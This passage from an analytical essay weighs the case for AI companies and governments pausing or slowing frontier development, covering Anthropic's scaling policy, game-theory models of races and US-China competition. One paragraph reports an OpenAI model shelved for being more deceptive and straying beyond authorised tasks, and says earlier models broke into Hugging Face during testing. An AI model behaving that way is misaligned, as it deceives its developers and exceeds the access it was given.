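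Anthropic commits to delay in cases where the inevitability argument is weakest. It does so when it has a long lead, so nobody else will soon create the same danger, and when every close competitor is careful, so a delay won't give the lead to a careless one. But it makes no firm promise for the case that worries people most, in which a rival with poor safeguards is close behind. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

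The burden of proof also favours continuing. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so they may rarely have clear evidence of a lead. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment to match the others. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance (an invented figure) of being able to show that its risks are contained, the chance that all four could do so would be 41%. If two companies adopt the same rule, each may wait for the other to demonstrate strong safety measures first.

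In July Anthropic clarified that it will judge whether progress has dramatically accelerated by comparing it with the historical pace. If AI tools speed up research but overall progress is constant or slowing, the company won't count this as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. Anthropic reasons, sensibly, that a steady trend is less likely to turn into a sudden explosion. But the commitments to delay may apply later under this test than they would if Anthropic compared progress with what it would have been without AI tools.

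If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must defend that decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report has to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. These requirements give other people a better chance to find the weak premise in the inevitability argument, though they don't make the argument sound.

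### The defence and the objections

The fullest defence is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy. Karnofsky describes a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to persuade others that it is high. Biological risks were still in this zone nine months after Anthropic had strengthened its protections as a precaution. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a company that paused in these conditions as raising a false alarm. He also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

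Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't depend on rivals. Under the old policy, if Anthropic's staff concluded that a model had passed a high threshold, the company might have to stop work, at enormous cost and with little public benefit. He felt great pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, though he doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements. This is a real drawback of the old promise. However, any expensive safety rule gives companies a reason to understate the danger, and having outsiders assess the models might reduce that pressure without removing the rule.

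He accepts that a lone pause to "sound the alarm" could one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics, but he objects to promising one in advance. His forecast of how people would react dates from February 2026. By September several chief executives were calling for a slowdown, so a pause that autumn would have been easier to take seriously.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise was never unconditional, because it included a clause about competitors. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and relax them if others fell short. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

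Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and they doubt that people would react the same way to a report in which the company admits high risk but defends deployment. Other companies might weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. And if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for regulation.

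Their verdict is mixed but became more favourable as they studied the policy. They prefer openly dropping the promise to keeping it and then using the escape clause, which would tempt the company to argue that its added risk was small "even when it wasn't". They also prefer dropping the promise to pausing, partly because they agree that the collective action problem is real. They conclude that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

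Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. This matters beyond Anthropic's reputation, because if the company offers to stop when its rivals stop, they have to believe it will keep its word even when stopping becomes hard.

### Calls to slow down in September 2026

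Seven months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He expected progress would "still seem fast". In a second essay, on November 30, he rejected a complete stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

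A lone slowdown has the same weakness as a lone pause, but to a lesser degree. A company that works at half speed for six months falls about three months behind. This gives it a strong reason to want its competitors to slow down too, and Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver.

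On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs treated the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement between competitors. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption from antitrust law for its *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

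If the plaintiffs are right, the law strengthens the case for stopping alone relative to stopping together, because a company can halt its own research without an agreement. A public offer to stop if others do is closer to the conduct the plaintiffs complain about, but their claim is only an allegation, and a government could invite companies to make such offers.

OpenAI soon provided an example of one company delaying a release. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had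 authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The delay kept OpenAI's customers from using a model with known faults. As with accidents, a rival's faulty model wouldn't have reduced this harm, so the first premise of the inevitability argument is false here.

Withholding the model probably had little effect on the race. OpenAI had a replacement on the market within about two months, and nobody has shown that a rival held anything back in response. Shelving the model also did not prevent it from causing harm inside the company, since OpenAI's earlier models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can withhold a product alone and return to the market soon afterwards, but it provides little evidence about a halt in training, because OpenAI kept developing models.

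### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Around the beginning of November, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop at once, whether or not anyone else does. His definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

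Alexander compares two kinds of plan. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, which he supports and considers the best outcome. Plan C covers what to do without one. In the summary by one of its critics, Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Plan C has four steps:

1. The companies that care most about alignment race ahead and widen their lead over the rest.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, those companies agree a pause among themselves.
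3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, which leaves much of the hope for a good outcome with Plan C. Stopping alone damages Plan C because the companies and employees who respond to the appeal are the ones who care about safety. Once they stop, only the others are left developing frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA would also make Plan A less likely.

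In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) supports him with an economic argument. Monitoring and delay cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has some market power and a lead over its competitors. If the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, the automation company that Barnett and colleagues founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

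Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that the best version of a lone pause includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. In that version, one leading company announces that it has stopped capability research, moves the researchers to alignment and product work, and invites others to join. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition. If others don't pause, the company starts training again.

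Irving also argues that getting a company to pause outright is sometimes no harder than getting it to promise to pause if others do. To keep the conditional promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't usually do. The commitments in Anthropic's appendix, for example, depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors that the company may never have. Under Irving's plan, the paused company must still eventually judge whether others have followed, but its capability research stays stopped while it decides.

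Lifland proposes something similar, though not for one company. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show seriousness, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the actions in dispute help both plans, even if they help one more than the other. An extreme version of SURA could hurt Plan C. He expects reasonable versions to help it on balance, though he admits that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. He adds that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

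Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to the rule behind Plan C. He thinks it amounts to the openly nationalistic case for racing, which is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it first. He draws on Alexander's own earlier writing, which recommended methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest argument is one such method, but racing works equally well for anyone who is sure of their own good intentions.

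This objection is related to the unilateralist's curse. If every company that considers itself the most careful speeds up to stay ahead of the others, they all go faster, and the company that most overestimates its own carefulness has the strongest reason to race. A company may be right about itself, but its sincere belief isn't enough to justify speeding up, so a company following Plan C should want outsiders to check its claim to be safer.

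*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he does favour bargaining. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But if the bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should "unilaterally surrender". He wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible, but he stays on it because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

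In one of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens plans to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The comparisons differ in how dangerous the better side's own project is. Ukraine's army may do harm, but it makes a Russian victory less likely and doesn't threaten to cause the same disaster itself, whereas a safety-minded AI company might cause the catastrophe it hopes to prevent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% if a careless company builds superintelligence first. If the chance is 10% when a careful company builds it first, Alexander's comparisons fit fairly well. If it is 50%, Pace's fit better, because the careful company reduces the risk only slightly and may speed up the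 race by competing. The disagreement about analogies is therefore partly about alignment, and people who expect alignment to fail under racing conditions have little reason to want Plan C.

### Two kinds of race

Whether a lone pause can work also depends on what the other companies want. In the tables below, two companies each either stop or continue capability research. Each cell uses invented numbers to show the value of the outcome to Company A and then to Company B, counting both profit and safety.

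In this race, continuing is best for each company whatever the other does:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

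In a second race, each company prefers to stop if the other stops:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two companies, A and B, are in what game theorists call a stag hunt or an assurance game if each would rather stop when the other does, but neither wants to stop alone. This fits companies that think hurried superintelligence would probably destroy them along with everyone else, and so prefer a safe delay to winning alone. A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is above 50%. A visible pause by A could persuade B to stop too, because B may have been continuing only for fear that A would.

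Karnofsky writes that today's environment doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies would sign an enforceable agreement to stop, since both would be better off. He seems to mean that some rivals wouldn't sign, because they don't think a joint pause would be better than a race. If so, one company stopping alone wouldn't persuade them to stop, nor would an offer to stop together, and only a government could make them. This claim is about particular companies that he chose not to name, so outsiders can't easily check it.

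### What a conditional pause costs

In the prisoner's dilemma above, B continues whatever A does, so a single pause by A achieves nothing. Irving's plan changes this by making A's later choices depend on B's. Suppose the companies face the same choice every month for a year. A stops for the first month and announces that it will start again if B hasn't stopped by the second.

If B ignores the offer, it gets 4 in the first month and 1 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 15. If B stops from the second month and both companies stay stopped, it gets 4 + (11 × 3) = 37. B now has a good reason to stop too, even though its preferences in any single month haven't changed.

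A's risk is fairly small. Without a pause, A would get 12 over the year. With one, it gets 33 if B follows and 11 if B doesn't. If f is the probability that B follows, the pause is worthwhile for A when

33f + 11(1 − f) > 12,

which is true if f is above about 4.5%. A company could be quite pessimistic about its rivals and still think a month's pause was worth trying.

The result depends on A being able to resume without lasting damage. If B doesn't follow and the lost month permanently halves what A gets afterwards, A ends the year with 5.5 instead of 11, and f has to exceed about 24%. Such damage could happen if customers left for good, or if A's best researchers moved to B because they wanted to work on new models. Irving's suggestion of moving researchers to product and alignment work is partly a way to limit this damage.

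B must also believe that A will do as it says, and A must be able to tell whether B has stopped, since a company could announce a pause and keep training in secret. The threat to resume also becomes weaker as the end of the race approaches. If B expects to build superintelligence next month, it doesn't care much what A will do the month after. So a conditional pause has a better chance if a company tries it early, while there are still many months in which to reward or punish the others. But Karnofsky's grey zone makes an early pause harder, because there is less evidence then to persuade anyone that a pause is needed.

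With more companies, it matters how close behind the others are. If four rivals also stop and a fifth doesn't, the pause lasts only until the fifth catches up, though that may still be enough time to do something useful.

### How long a lead lasts, and who spends it

Plan C relies on the careful companies having a lead when it matters. In the pseudonymous post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's apparent strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

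Suppose, again with invented figures, that Company A reaches the critical point one month before Company B and five months before a careless Company C. The risk of catastrophe at that point is 50%, and each month of concentrated safety work reduces the remaining risk by a tenth. If A pauses alone until B catches up, the risk falls to 45%. If A and B pause together for four months, it falls to about 33%. Most of the benefit comes from the agreement, which supports Alexander's preference for a joint pause over a lone one or none. An antitrust ruling against such agreements could therefore leave the risk much higher.

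Suppose A and B can't agree on a joint pause, and A drops out before the critical point. B arrives first, with a four-month lead over C. If B spends that lead on safety, the risk is again about 33%, which is lower than the 45% A could have achieved. If B spends none of it, the risk is 50%. A's presence reduces the expected risk only if the chance that B would use its lead well is below about 29%. A safety-minded company that calls itself irreplaceable therefore has to show that the next company would behave much worse.

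Racing also shortens the time left for safety research before the critical point. If A's participation brings that point forward by six months, and each month of ordinary safety research would have cut the remaining risk by 2%, the lost research would have reduced the risk from 50% to about 44%. That loss slightly outweighs the benefit of A's one-month pause. If A brings the date forward by only a week, the loss is very small. Amodei's estimate that others would build the same technology "nearly as fast" is therefore important to the defence of Plan C, but if others are that close behind, A also has very little lead to use for a pause.

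A company's lead helps reduce AI risk only if the company uses it to work on safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, counts three things as necessary for developing advanced AI safely: progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and capability restraint, which is the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. A company that pauses while its engineers only improve its products has shown restraint without reducing the risk that made it stop. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead is some evidence that it would use a lead well. The commitment would be stronger if Anthropic specified how much of its staff and computing power would go to safety during the delay.

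CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favour, including that its commercial success gives it political influence and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. A long pause might weaken its political influence, but a short one might increase it if legislators found a warning more convincing from a company that had given up income to make it.

### Employees who resign

Alexander's definition of SURA includes the view that worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. A resignation differs from a company's pause because the company usually replaces the employee and carries on, as in Glover's example of the scientist and the weapons job.

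How much a resignation changes the company's work depends on the replacement. If a capabilities engineer leaves and the company takes three months to find somebody equally good, it loses three months of one person's work. If the engineer was exceptional, the loss lasts longer. The same is true of an alignment researcher, except that the lost work would have made the company's models safer. So resigning does more direct good, or less direct harm, when the person worked on capabilities than when they worked on safety. Alexander's objection is most convincing against the demand that both leave.

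Resignations can also change who makes the decisions. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to an unsafe release. If 20 of them resign and only 2 of their replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 12. This is a drawback of resigning even if the replacements are just as skilled. It matters less if management ignores objections anyway, which employees are often well placed to judge.

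The main argument for resigning is that it makes a person's warning more credible to outsiders, who have more reason to believe someone who gives up a large salary than someone who expresses the same worry and keeps it. Mowshowitz thinks that quitting a major developer while raising the alarm obviously works. Raising the alarm is essential, because outsiders may take a silent departure for an ordinary change of job. A resignation over a particular decision, unlike one over general unease, also gives journalists and legislators something to investigate.

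Employees who stay may also keep access to information they would lose by resigning. Anthropic's policy requires the company to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides something important. Anthropic also says it won't impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, so its employees may be able to speak out without leaving, though they would still have to consider how doing so would affect their careers there.

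Employees can make their departure conditional, much as Irving suggests for companies. If 50 researchers tell management that they will leave unless it delays a release, the company has a reason to delay before it loses anyone, and if it does delay, the researchers keep their jobs and influence. Employees who are hard to replace can make the strongest threat, because their resignations would change the most, so they have the best chance of getting the delay without resigning.

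## The claim that China will build it anyway

Even if every American company agreed to stop, they would still face the objection that Chinese companies would carry on. This objection is a specific version of the industry's belief that if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will, which Martin describes as "collective fatalism" in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

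Vice President JD Vance made this argument in a May 2025 interview, when he asked whether China would pause if the United States did and worried about Americans ending up under the power of Chinese AI. Companies make the argument too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's call in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

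President Trump gave the same answer on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security.

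Two of Trump's advisers replied differently. David Sacks wrote that AI leaders could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, said that companies worried about their own technology could "just stop", according to *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is hard to reconcile with the president's position, because if a slowdown would hand China the lead, it would do so whether the government ordered it or the companies chose it.

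China's foreign ministry also rejected the calls for a slowdown. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

The argument combines four claims that people can test separately:

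1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China would continue if the United States slowed down.
3. China's progress doesn't depend on American progress.
4. It would be worse if China arrived first.

The first three would show that American restraint achieves little. The fourth is needed to show that restraint does harm.

### How far behind China is

Most public estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of many benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so China was about three months behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2,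 scored 368.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag also depends on which index is used to measure it. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that on another index the model was ahead of Fable 5.1 and only three points behind the leader.

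Benchmarks may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. Benchmarks also tend to cover tasks that people have already thought to test. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

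Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This could make the American lead longer than it looks, although Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

The first claim is therefore well supported if "close" means within a year. But US officials don't always describe the race as close. On September 29 Trump said "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A long lead would make a slowdown less risky, so the argument that the US can't safely slow down depends on the lead being short.

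A short US lead over China doesn't make this argument sound either. Lifland thinks that making the risk of superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead. He concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement, because it could not slow down for that long alone.

### Whether China would continue

Chinese companies would almost certainly keep making commercial models if American companies slowed down, because they have customers and their government wants the technology. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that China would also build superintelligence on about the same schedule.

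There is much less evidence for that. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called the race narrative a most dangerous fiction. He argued that there was little sign of a Chinese state effort to win such a race, and that American talk of one could provoke it. If he is right, US officials who cite the race as a reason to hurry are making the race they predict more likely.

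China's public statements fit this reading, but they are weak evidence because a government can call for caution while funding a secret project. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

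Beijing's rejection of the September appeal doesn't show how it would answer an even-handed offer. In his essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China but also for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to keep the United States ahead. A Chinese official could want a mutual slowdown and still refuse one designed to keep China behind. Kratsios expected productive talks with China about avoiding shared risks, and those talks would be a better test of how Beijing would respond to an even-handed offer.

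### Whether China needs American progress

A country that is behind in AI can learn from the leader's published methods, train on the outputs of the leader's models, or buy chips from the same suppliers. The more China depends on these, the more an American slowdown would delay it too.

Let L be the American lead and D the length of an American delay, both in months. Let k be the share of that delay that passes on to China, from 0 for a fully independent rival to 1 for a fully dependent one. After the delay, the remaining lead is

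L − (1 − k)D.

With a lead of three months, the results are as follows (the values of k are invented):

| Share of the delay that passes on to China | Lead after a six-month delay | Longest delay before China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | China leads by 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | None | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 1.8 months | 15 months |

The share probably changes during a delay, although people who say that China will build it anyway usually assume the first row. A follower can keep using what the leader has already published or released, so it would close the gap quickly at first. Once it caught up, it would have to make its own discoveries and fund its own failed experiments, so a longer American delay would slow it down more. A short pause could therefore erase most of the lead without showing whether China could keep up the pace alone.

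The history of GPT-3 suggests that followers learned a great deal from OpenAI's paper. For today's models, people argue mainly about distillation, training one model on another's outputs. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and tightened their defences in the summer of 2026. Over the next two months, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models, and many observers concluded that they had lost their means of catching up. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot had already attributed the improvement in its previous model, K3, to original work on architecture.

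This counts against the extreme version of the theory. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was 64, so the lag shrank even though American companies had added defences against copying. But one release isn't enough to establish that Moonshot no longer needs American outputs. It could have used outputs that it or others collected earlier, and the defences may not have worked.

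Money also affects followers' independence. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, and rejects the claim that China is certain to catch up. For example, closed labs might pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a developer with few users can't easily copy.

### The chip seller's version

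NVIDIA has applied the argument to its own exports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that American policy was based on the false assumption that China couldn't make AI chips. In his view, refusing to sell costs an American company revenue and gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market in which to improve.

The US government has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with earlier rules, which halted sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%. A January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case review and limited the volume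 of sales. China discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so an American licence did not guarantee a sale.

NVIDIA is right that China makes AI chips, but the argument depends on how many it can make, how soon, and how good they are. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Reuters reported that by the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of NVIDIA's H200 chips for 2026, while NVIDIA had about 700,000 in stock.

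Adding that stock alone to Huawei's planned 910C output would have more than doubled the number of chips, and the H200 is also faster. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, so China's total supply would have grown by a smaller proportion. Still, the orders are good evidence that buyers did not think domestic chips could replace American ones in 2026. Chinese companies would have had little reason to order H200s that added nothing to what they could get at home.

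Huang's point about a protected market is harder to answer, because he claims that refusal changes what China makes later. Suppose China makes 1 million chips in the first year (all the figures here are invented). If the United States sells it another million a year, Chinese output grows by 20% a year. If the United States refuses, the protected market raises that growth to 50%. China then gets fewer new chips under refusal in each of the first three years and more from the fourth. The total number it has acquired stays lower under refusal until the fifth year. So NVIDIA could be right about the 2030s but wrong about the period in which superintelligence might arrive.

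Refusal might also raise growth by much less than that. China supports its chipmakers whether or not NVIDIA sells there, and extra demand can't increase output quickly if factories lack the right machines, which the United States also restricts. NVIDIA has a financial interest in its conclusion, as Anthropic does in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors. Either company could still be right, but these interests are reasons to prefer estimates from people who sell neither chips nor models.

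### What racing does to safety

If the rival is close and won't stop, a race can still make the outcome worse for both sides. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

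Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so the added danger costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en),

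or total safety if μ is at least en. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. Safety rises with μ, because a team gains less from cutting corners when capability matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
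|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, information about capabilities raises the risk because it lets a team see when cutting corners would help it win. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes full precautions only when it leads the second by at least e. With a smaller lead, Δ, it lowers its safety to Δ/e. A leader therefore cuts precautions when it learns that a rival is right behind it.

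This result also supports the case for a long US lead, since a leader far enough ahead can take full safety precautions. But the model takes capabilities as given and doesn't count the risk of speeding up to create that lead. There are other exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut back on safety. When capability and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own.

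The model also leaves out agreements, which usually require information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. Governments might reduce this conflict between secrecy and trust by sharing evidence that they are keeping to agreed precautions without publishing who is ahead, although inspectors would probably learn something about that too.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

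Amodei writes that everyone, not only Americans, would be in "grave danger" if China led in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

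The case for racing is clearest if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts that assumption for the sake of argument and argues that it makes racing self-defeating. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might attack the data centres first. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give the few people running it enormous power over their own country, which might end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

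Secrecy wouldn't solve the first problem. If China can spy on the project, it can copy the results and keep pace. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. But the decision reverses if an agreement, or a slower flow of American methods and chips to China, would reduce China's chance to below 10%.

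It also depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Let w be how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with losing control, and suppose China also has a 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm from holding back is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9w), which is greater than 0.1 only if w is above about 0.44. On these figures, someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be terrible, but much less than half as bad as human extinction, should hold back.

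On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, the two countries face what they call a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt between companies. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. John Strand, who runs a security company, described the same problem when he told TechRadar that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will do it too.

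The low threshold comes from assuming that winning alone is worth very little. If it were worth 9.5, mutual restraint would still be best for both, but each would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would show restraint. So governments that disagree about the value of winning would also disagree about how much verification they need. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be optimistic, since companies could train such a system in the same data centres that serve their ordinary customers.

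Defenders of an American lead can reply that they don't need to assume a decisive advantage. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes even Amodei's plan, which was meant to slow development without giving up the lead. A country that is somewhat ahead might defend its networks better or have more influence over international rules. This is a reasonable case for keeping up in AI generally, and Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But if the lead brings a smaller advantage, coming second is less dangerous, and avoiding it justifies less risk.

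### The German bomb

Several physicists who had fled Europe urged the Allies to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the American project at Los Alamos in 1944 for this reason. He thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a weapon.

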